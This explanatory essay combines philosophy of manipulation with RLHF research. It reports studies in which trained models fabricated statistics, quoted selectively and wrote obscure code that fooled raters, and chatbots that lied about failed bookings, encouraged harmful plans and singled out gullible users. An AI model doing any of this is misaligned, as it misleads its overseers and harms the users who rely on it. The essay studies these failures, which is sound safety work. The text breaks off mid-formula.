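# Do AI models manipulate the people who rate them? Three philosophical accounts tested on the evidence

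## What does it mean for a model to influence its own raters?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. People compare or grade what a model produces, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce output that the second predicts people will rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could work on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the process, whether a paid annotator, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or another AI model standing in for a person.

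Raters are there to tell good output from bad, and training makes a model produce more of whatever they rate highly, which may include output that only seems right. Wen and co-authors reported in 2024 that RLHF made a language model better at getting human raters to accept wrong answers, though a 2026 re-examination found serious faults in their study. If this does happen, it could be manipulation in the sense in which a salesman or a jealous friend manipulates people, or it could be a measurement error that resembles manipulation. Which it is depends partly on how training uses ratings and partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

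### From a rating to a changed model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard three-stage training recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. In the first stage, before any rating, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions instead of continuing the text.

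Suppose someone asks such a model how many times one can divide the product 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 100 by 7 and still get a whole number. The model writes two answers. Answer A is "16", with no explanation. Answer B is 14, with the explanation that fourteen of the numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 7 and each contributes one factor of 7. The correct answer is 16, because 49 and 98 each contribute two. A rater with only a minute to spend follows B's reasoning and prefers B, because A gives no reasoning to follow.

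In the second stage, developers collect a large number of such comparisons and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model adapted to give a single number for any piece of text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted theirs with a rule that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, and the rule is still common. Written for two answers, with r for the reward model's score, it gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers B:

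P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 0.3 and B scores 1.4, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is about 75 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns a high probability to the choices raters made.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers can combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company weighs. Developers usually also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

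A single comparison has little effect on the trained model. But if raters favour visible working across thousands of problems, the reward model will score it highly and the trained model will produce more of it. The reward model will score sound working above unsound working only to the extent that raters noticed the difference.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, developers also reward a model when an automatic check confirms its answer, so that reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Raters remain important where no such check exists. Lambert notes that the split between human and AI ratings for the newest models is not publicly known.

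### Correctness, verdict and score

Three things in the pipeline are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, how the rater judges it, and what score the reward model gives it. In the sevens problem, answer B is wrong, but the rater approves of it and the reward model correctly predicts that approval. The error is in the rater's judgment, not in the reward model's prediction.

Training can also fail because the reward model doesn't match the rater's judgment. Lambert mentions models that, after too much optimisation, repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their answers with special characters. The training signal favoured this text, though no rater would. Researchers call both failures "reward hacking", meaning that a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. But the model has influenced someone only when a wrong answer persuades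 the rater.

More data also affects the two failures differently. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. That makes sense, since a person who sees gibberish will mark it down and the reward model will adjust. But when the rater cannot see a mistake, new comparisons only reinforce it.

Their treatment of human error raises the same difficulty. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, which is a reasonable allowance for fatigue or a slip of the mouse. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors caused by a particular kind of output will not, and the reward model will learn them as if they were preferences.

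Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a comparison is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. A rater who picks the less bad of two wrong answers has made no mistake, so a wrong answer winning a comparison is weak evidence that it misled the rater. The evidence is much better when the rater marks a wrong answer as correct.

The best-known example is a robot that had to learn to grasp an object, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. The robot ended up holding its empty hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such anecdotes, traces the failure to the single viewpoint, from which a hand in front of an object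 looks much like a hand around it. The researchers dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help raters judge depth.

The post describes the case in one paragraph and an animation, with no figures for how often it happened. It shows that raters' verdicts can differ from the truth in practice, but little about how common that is. OpenAI wrote that systems like this can "trick the evaluators". Yet movements that hid the empty space behind the hand could win comparisons and so become more frequent, even if the robot had no idea that a person was watching. A warehouse worker who did the same in front of a supervisor's camera would be cheating. Is the robot doing the same kind of thing without the worker's motives, or is it cheating only when those motives are present?

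### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a friend wants to borrow your car. If she truthfully tells you that her train is cancelled, that she has insurance and that she will be back by six, she is using rational persuasion, because she gives you reasons and lets you weigh them. Threatening to tell your employer something embarrassing about you would be coercion, and claiming to have insurance when she doesn't would be deception. She might instead sigh and mention that she sat with you in hospital last spring. She hasn't lied or threatened you, but most people would call this a guilt trip, which is a standard example of manipulation.

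Some cases are harder to classify than that example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) discusses a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more often when they hear that 90 per cent survive than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Both statements are true and describe the same fact, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately chooses the first is manipulating the patient. Manipulation also cannot be defined as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, because that would include dressing smartly for a job interview. The applicant is trying to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

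Manipulation is hardest to distinguish from deception, because some philosophers treat deception as a special case of it. On their view, a manipulator may trick someone into a false belief, as a deceiver does, but also into unwarranted guilt, misplaced fear or attention to the wrong thing.

A model can rarely coerce the person grading its answers, because it normally has nothing to threaten them with. It is harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation or deception. A correct answer with clear working also makes approval more likely, and nobody should object to that. Answer B in the sevens problem falsely states that each multiple of 7 contributes exactly one seven, but a program so tangled that the rater gives up checking it may contain no false statement.

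What counts as manipulation is a separate question from when and why it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb is manipulating the terrorist, but most people would think it justified. Few philosophers therefore make wrongness part of the definition. Many hold that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection. Showing that a model manipulates its raters would not settle how bad that is. Even if the model does not manipulate them, its developers would still have a training signal that rewards wrong answers.

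### A word without an agreed definition

Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. Three proposals bear most directly on raters. The bypassing account defines manipulation as influence that goes around the target's reasoning or, in weaker versions, damages it. The covertness account defines it as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The exploitation account defines it as influence that works through a bias or weakness in the target's judgement.

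These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same case. The friend's guilt trip is no secret, so it is hard to count as manipulation on the covertness account, but it counts easily on the exploitation account if you are prone to guilt. The philosopher Anne Barnhill discusses a harder example in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. In 2012 Barack Obama's presidential campaign built a database of undecided voters and contacted them about his positions on the issues each cared about most. Barnhill assumes, for the sake of argument, that every message was true and informative. If we define manipulation in contrast to improving someone's understanding, the campaign would not have manipulated these voters. If manipulation depends on whether the voters reflected enough, we first have to decide how much of a candidate's programme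 a voter ought to consider, and people who agree on the definition could still disagree about that.

Shlomo Cohen, in a book of 2025 that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses at length, concludes that there is no definition to find. Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept: no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient, and an influence is more or less manipulative according to how closely it resembles the clearest examples. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make the metaphor apt:

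- the influencer intends to work on the target in this mechanical way;
- the influence operates by getting into the target's head;
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects the target does not want;
- it departs from what one would expect in the situation.

The robot hand has only some of the features on this list. Its behavior was not transparent to the rater, had an effect the rater did not want, and was far from what anyone expected of a grasping robot. But there is no evidence of intention, and the single camera angle limited what the rater could see, which would be a stretch to call a psychological vulnerability. On Cohen's view, the hand's behavior therefore lies somewhere on a continuum, and there is no sharp answer to whether it is "really" manipulation. This fits the way people talk about such cases, but two people who weigh the features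 differently can reach different verdicts, and the view gives no way to decide between them. Cohen also counts a good deal of harmless social smoothing as manipulation, such as putting a nervous guest at ease, so calling something manipulation is much less of an accusation on this view than it usually is.

Barnhill's doubt is more practical. When people call an influence manipulative, Barnhill advises first asking which feature of it prompted the complaint and whether that feature is objectionable, rather than whether they have used the word correctly. The influence may be covert, contain false claims, mislead without them, give people a skewed selection of information, fail to engage their deliberation in a setting that calls for it, or play on a weakness.

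One reason for this advice is that people are unlikely to agree on a definition. The more important reason is that strict definitions can exclude things that deserve attention. If manipulation must be hidden, then an advertisement that openly stokes racial fear is not manipulation, and an inquiry into manipulation might leave it out. Similarly, a study that looked only for hidden influence on raters would miss an answer that wins their approval through open flattery.

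Barnhill also suggests looking beyond the person being influenced. People complain about manipulated elections as well as manipulated voters, and the complaint about elections is that someone has distorted a process. That seems to fit RLHF. A paid annotator may lose nothing by approving a wrong answer, but the approval is used to train the reward model and may hurt people who later rely on the trained model.

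The definitions are still useful. Barnhill recommends them as a source of ideas about what can be wrong with an influence, and developers can use them similarly, because each account points to a different fix. If the rater fails to notice something, developers can make it visible, as the white lines did for the robot hand. If the answer bypasses her reasoning, they can give her the time and means to reason about it. If it works through a bias, they can try to correct for the bias in the rater or in the reward. The white lines would not have helped the rater who accepted fourteen sevens, because everything she needed was already on the screen. She might have done better with a few more minutes, a calculator, or a reward that gives no credit for tidy working until someone has checked it.

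## Does training on approval teach models to convince people of wrong answers?

The sevens problem is only an illustration. Testing whether training on approval produces more answers like B requires questions with known answers, raters who have to judge without knowing them, and the same model before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reports the best-known experiment of this kind.

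Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry, because the developers did not aim for it. Earlier researchers had mostly studied intended sophistry, by instructing a model to deceive people, fine-tuning it on malicious examples, or using a reward they knew a model could exploit. Such experiments can show how a misleading model behaves, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. Wen and colleagues said they used a standard pipeline, with nothing in the reward, the data or the prompts that pushed towards deception. Most of the study's importance depends on that claim, and most of the criticism concerns it.

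### A reading task and a programming task

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 English words). Groups of readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes. The model had to pick an option and argue for it.

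The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of that problem's tests (34 on average).

Both models were small. For reading, Wen and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming they started from DeepSeek-Coder, of the same size, and fine-tuned it on 2,148 correct programs. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

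- a task-specific reward model for reading, fitted to people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions;
- a general reward model for reading, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two chatbots' answers;
- a fixed rule for programming, which gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 if it did not.

For the programming task, the researchers used a rule as the reward because they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. The rule imitates raters in a pilot study, who checked each program with an average of 2.4 tests of their own, all with simple inputs. It matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49). The rule was therefore a good stand-in for a hurried programmer, but the programming run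 used no human ratings, and the rule directly rewarded passing simple tests.

Wen and colleagues brought in human raters after training to judge the output of the initial and the trained models. They hired 45 people on the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task and 20 students for the programming task. After a practice round they dropped those who cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model, which left 35 readers and 10 programmers. The readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programmers all had experience with Python.

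Readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage on the screen. Reading the passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, so they had to search it for relevant parts or trust the argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on test inputs. Raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and anything above 50 counted as approval.

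Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at the 75 per cent level, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict at the 75 per cent level, and $1 for a wrong one with full confidence. The programmers' scheme was meant to discourage noncommittal answers, but it also rewarded overconfidence. A programmer with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as real probabilities. This matters less for the main figures, because they depend only on whether a rater approved and the scheme was the same for both models.

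### More approval, but no more correct answers

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three runs. Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 percentage points with the general reward on the reading task, while approval rose by 9.4 points. The raters' error rate includes both correct outputs judged wrong and wrong outputs judged correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct.

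| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False positive rate, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Raters accepted 41% of the initial model's wrong answers and 65% of those from the model trained with the task-specific reward. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase was not caused by the two versions failing on different questions. Each comparison included about a hundred such questions.

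After that training, raters on the reading task were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Their error rate had risen by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0, so they must also have rejected more correct answers than before. In programming, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3. Since correctness had barely changed, nearly all of the extra approval was for wrong programs.

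The error rate went up for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. It rose for 71 per cent of readers with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent of readers with the general one, and 90 per cent of programmers. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten raters and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading run).

Raters also did not seem to try less hard with the trained models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained models' output (558 seconds against 540), wrote slightly more tests and varied them more. Time spent is weak evidence of how hard readers tried, because they used the full three minutes allowed with both models.

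### How wrong answers won approval

Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to find out what had persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the initial model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question concerned the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The initial model defended the wrong option with vague remarks about publishers having more to invest. The trained model defended the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage, with many percentages and sums in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues report that it fabricated these statistics. The rater wrote "Agree!" and cited the statistics as a reason.

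Other wrong answers used real quotations. One question asked whether the Belphins, beings in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. Both the initial model and the trained model wrongly chose the alien race and quoted the story in support. A rater saw that the initial model's quotation was irrelevant. The trained model picked fragments that seemed relevant, and the rater wrote that it had provided the evidence needed. Looking up these quotations in the story would not have exposed the mistake, because the choice of fragments misled the rater.

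The trained model also contradicted itself less. In one case the initial model began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and the rater noticed. Sometimes the trained model's consistency hid a gap in its reasoning. One question was about how hybrid journals, which make some articles free and charge for the rest, differ from fully open ones. The trained model argued that because hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free, the journals were practising "green" open access. That doesn't follow, since green open access means that authors deposit a copy in a public archive. But the argument was phrased as "since this, then that", and the rater found the logic reasonable.

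The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and more branching. One wrong program from the initial model kept its logic in a short function called "check", where the rater could find the error. The trained model's program for the same problem consisted of nested loops and conditions. The rater gave up trying to follow it and wrote some tests instead. The program passed them all, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the dataset's own tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program the rater had rejected.

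This pattern was common. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Training on two simple tests would be expected to produce programs that pass simple tests, but the experiment shows that this carried over to tests that raters wrote later and that were not used in training.

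Wen and colleagues selected all these cases as examples. They measured helper functions and branching across many programs, but did not count how often each kind of argument appeared. So the cases show that raters fell for fabricated statistics and selective quotation, but not how much of the rise from 41 to 65 is due to either.

### Training on correctness, and a failed detector

Wen and colleagues also tested whether any reinforcement learning makes output more persuasive, whatever the reward. They trained the models again and rewarded only true correctness, which meant choosing the right option in the reading task and passing every test in the programming task. Raters then judged output on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate increased much less than before, so the content of the reward made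 a difference. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded good explanations, and raters often chose "unsure".

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Other researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in its instructions. That probe distinguished bad output from good with a score of 99.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A similar probe on the RLHF-trained programming model did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues tried a more flexible classifier and many settings.

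They conclude that a detector which works on intended sophistry may fail on the unintended kind. That is a fair warning, but the failure has more than one possible explanation. A sleeper agent has learned to switch between two ways of writing code, which gives a probe a difference to detect. A small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign of the error. The result therefore can't show that the model knew its program was wrong and hid this.

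### What the code revealed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in ICLR's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran the study's published code on the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original study, the reward rose and accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. The released model from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases. The original team had not known this.

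A model that can find the answer in a story does not need to favour one answer letter. Chandna and colleagues searched the code for an explanation and found that during training it cut off every story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question unambiguously. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o answered that it did not. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge, since it answered more than nine in ten questions correctly from the full text. But the wording was strict, because a fragment can make one option more likely without settling the question.

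The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the trained model's argument, but none of the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received a fragment of it, so a reader could easily assume the omission was shorthand.

Suppose a question is about the end of a story, but the model has seen only the opening. It guesses B and supports the guess with an invented quotation. The reward model can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and scores the argument by how good it sounds. Another attempt with a better-sounding quotation will score higher, and the model loses no reward by choosing the same letter every time. After thousands of rounds, the model may be much better at arguing, but it probably won't be much better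 at finding answers, because little in its input or reward would help it learn to do that.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version in which both the trained model and the reward model received the full story. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50. (They also describe the training curve as running from 36 to 70 per cent. It dipped early on, when many answers were incomplete.) The reward rose along with accuracy, and the model no longer favoured one letter.

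This is the opposite of the original result, but several things changed at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing text. To check this, Chandna and colleagues did a further run that kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story clearly accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not come back, so something about Llama 2 or the original instructions must have contributed to it. This run therefore doesn't support their claim that the reward hacking in the original run was "entirely due" to the missing information.

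One candidate is in the new instructions. They told the model that a checker would mark each quotation as genuine or not, and told the reward model to distrust unmarked quotations. This makes fabricating quotations a poor strategy even when nobody has the story. It may well be good practice, but it does more than fix a bug.

They also count a run as reward hacking only when the reward goes up and accuracy goes down. A run where the reward goes up while accuracy stays at chance doesn't count, although it would be close to what Wen and colleagues found with human raters, whose approval rose while correctness barely changed.

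The programming task has milder versions of the same faults. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The model might have learned to write dense code to fit that limit, which would make its programs less readable for reasons unrelated to what raters notice. Chandna and colleagues did not run a corrected version of this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there.

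They also recruited no human raters, so they can't say whether people would have found the corrected model's wrong answers more or less convincing. They did not re-run the task-specific reward, though it lacked the story too, and they did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, which was close to the limit of their budget.

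Their conclusions are more modest than the title suggests. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems, though the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators. They think the risk is plausible for future models, but they dispute that this study measured it under normal conditions and consider the reported effects "likely significantly inflated".

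### Was it unintended?

Jiaxin Wen, the lead author, and co-authors replied when the re-examination appeared on a discussion forum. They described their experiment as a "model organism", a small system that researchers build to study a failure, and said that a flawed reward was part of the design. They had not prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive people. They argued that a pipeline is not intentional just because a model can exploit its reward, since any training with a human preference model would then count. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a rater with too little time to check a long text. They added that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They granted that the largest laboratories probably have the resources to avoid doing so, and that intentionality is a matter of degree.

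The reply is partly persuasive, because nobody on the team set out to make a model that misleads people, and real, hurried raters do approve things they have not checked. But a rater with three minutes and the passage on the screen can look up a quotation, as some evidently did, while a reward model without the passage cannot. In the earlier debate experiments that the reply cites as a precedent, judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reply also gives no reason why the *trained* model should see only a tenth of the story, when a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would give it the whole text.

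The word "unintended" implies here that the developers did not aim to mislead people, which seems true. It also implies that they followed ordinary practice, so other developers should expect the same result, but this is doubtful for the reading task. A mistake in the code is unintended, but its effects are weak evidence of how the code would behave without it.

The faults also make some other findings harder to interpret. A model that has seen only the opening of a story has to invent any quotation from the end, so the fabricated evidence may have come partly from the shortened text. The control run, whose rising correctness Wen and colleagues took as a sign that their training code worked, is also less clear. On the reading task the model presumably still saw only fragments, and it may have learned from the few that were sufficient, or picked up which kind of option tends to be right.

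### Later experiments with AI raters

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with its faults corrected. The closest later experiments use AI raters, and they help answer a question the re-examination leaves open, whether the effect occurs only when the rater lacks the relevant information.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The rater, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was correct. It saw the whole problem and the whole written solution, but could solve only about two thirds of such problems itself. The trained model's accuracy rose to a peak of about 73 per cent and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the rater's verdicts became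 less and less accurate. A model rewarded for true correctness peaked at about 77 per cent. Training therefore ended up exploiting the rater's mistakes even though the rater could see the full solution, but only after a period in which the model really improved.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found less improvement and more exploitation with much smaller models. Wang trained two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems, using eight AI raters in twelve pairings. The raters saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Approval rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems did not improve by more than four percentage points in any of them. When a rater with 3 billion parameters judged the smaller model, approval rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per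 cent. The rater's false positive rate rose from about 27 to 86 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter rater from the same family, the false positive rate rose less, from 16 to 47 per cent, and accuracy did not fall.

One of the answers the larger rater accepted looks much like the one with fourteen sevens. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

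Wang also included a control run that rewarded true correctness. The larger of the two models improved by 5.4 points in that run, so its lack of progress under AI raters was due to the raters. The smaller model made no detectable gain in the control run, so its flat accuracy under AI raters can't be attributed to the raters. Wang also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which would probably have slowed the exploitation.

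These model raters stay fixed throughout training, whereas a person might start to notice a recurring trick. A person can also get tired, or be impressed by statistics in a way that a model is not. The two experiments are good evidence that training pushes a model towards exploiting a rater's mistakes even when the rater has all the information, but weaker evidence about how much people would be fooled.

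Fabrication does not depend on missing information either. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another model as the juror. The prosecutor had the complete list of evidence. They rewarded it only for correct formatting and for how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. With a juror who began sceptical, the prosecutor's fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. Logical argument also tended to move the juror, but the reward did not distinguish it from fabrication. Nobody asked for fabrication, but persuasion was the stated goal, so this is not unintended sophistry in the original sense.

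### What one can still infer

The re-examination does not overturn the finding that human raters, who earned more for being right, accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the initial ones. It does undermine the explanation for that finding, and therefore any estimate of how large the effect would be in competent training. The figures of 65 and 70 per cent come from a setup in which the model mostly could not know the answer and the reward model could not check it. The programming result holds up better, but it is based on ten raters, and training used a rule instead of human ratings.

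The models in the original study learned to satisfy a reward model or a pair of simple tests, and what they learned also worked on the human raters, none of whom took part in the training. The criticism doesn't affect this finding. The result wasn't inevitable, since garbled text can also score well with a reward model without fooling anyone.

Together, the experiments suggest that the outcome depends on whether the model can raise its score more easily by being right or by exploiting the rater's errors. In the corrected reading run, the model could find the answer in the story and the reward model could check it there, so correct answers scored better and accuracy rose by 23 points. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics runs, being right raised the score until the model had learned most of what it could from this rater, and then exploiting the rater's errors became easier. In the original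 reading runs, almost from the start, the model could not raise its score by being right. If this interpretation is correct, training on approval doesn't always teach deception, but the danger grows as tasks get harder for raters to check. The interpretation rests on only a handful of experiments with different models and raters, and nobody has tested it on people by varying how much they can check.

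The question of manipulation depends less on how common such answers are. Raters approved the invented statistics, the selective quotation from the Belphin story, the "green" journals and the tangled program, and in each case we can ask whether the rater was manipulated or merely mistaken.

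## In what other ways do models win ratings they do not deserve?

Wen and colleagues' raters were all trying to judge whether an answer was correct. Many ratings take less effort. A user may click thumbs-up because a reply was encouraging, or because an assistant says it has booked a flight. Researchers have studied both situations without using Wen and colleagues' code.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

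Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Other language models played the users and gave all the ratings. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and an update made the replies they liked more likely and the ones they disliked less likely. The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between two, so it suits the feedback companies get free from their users.

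The experiment had four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards support for it. The chatbot learned to encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips.
- **Booking assistance.** The user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of it, or to carry on as if it had not tried.
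- **Action advice.** The user is undecided about something harmful, such as trying a first cigarette. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Political questions.** The user's opinion shows in the question. The chatbot, which already tended to agree with users, learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

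These habits appeared within a few rounds and then got worse. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers had set up the simulated users to reward such replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It tests whether training will lead an initially well-behaved model to give harmful replies when some users reward them, and it easily did. Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this.

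They tested that argument in the therapy setting by making only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The other users gave sensible feedback. Each conversation began with background hinting that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else proper advice. The result also held when the background didn't describe gameable users as gullible.

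A chatbot that encouraged everybody would lose the approval of the other 98 per cent, so it earns the most reward by telling the two groups apart. Paid annotators are less exposed to this targeting, because a model usually has no information about the person who will grade its answer and can learn only what works on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal something about who they are.

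Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning, hidden from the user, before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often it included a plan to manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. This may not show intention, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply. The researchers had not used written reasoning during training, and they suspect that the model was producing justifications for what training had already taught it to do.

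### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. Even at 75 per cent of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as it had before training, presumably because nothing in the tests marked a user as gameable.

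Next they had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations with harmful replies before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to look for harm;
- a written set of principles;
- a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off;
- the general instruction again, with rejected replies kept as examples of what not to do.

Filtering often helped, but no version of it was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it made the problem harder to detect. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to question whether the user should book at all. The judge recognised lies about bookings but often missed this kind of steering. A user would eventually have discovered the lie, but someone who decides not to travel may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

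In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from the borderline replies the judge let through and went further in the same direction. A second rater with different blind spots is therefore useful, but training can also exploit whatever that rater misses.

### Errors kept out of the log

The booking chatbot could lie because the user never saw the error message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of situation mathematically. It uses a formula, rather than a person or a language model, to represent a rater who sees only part of what an agent did, has beliefs about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever run the rater expects to be more valuable.

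Call the true value of a run G, and the value the rater would estimate from what she sees G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

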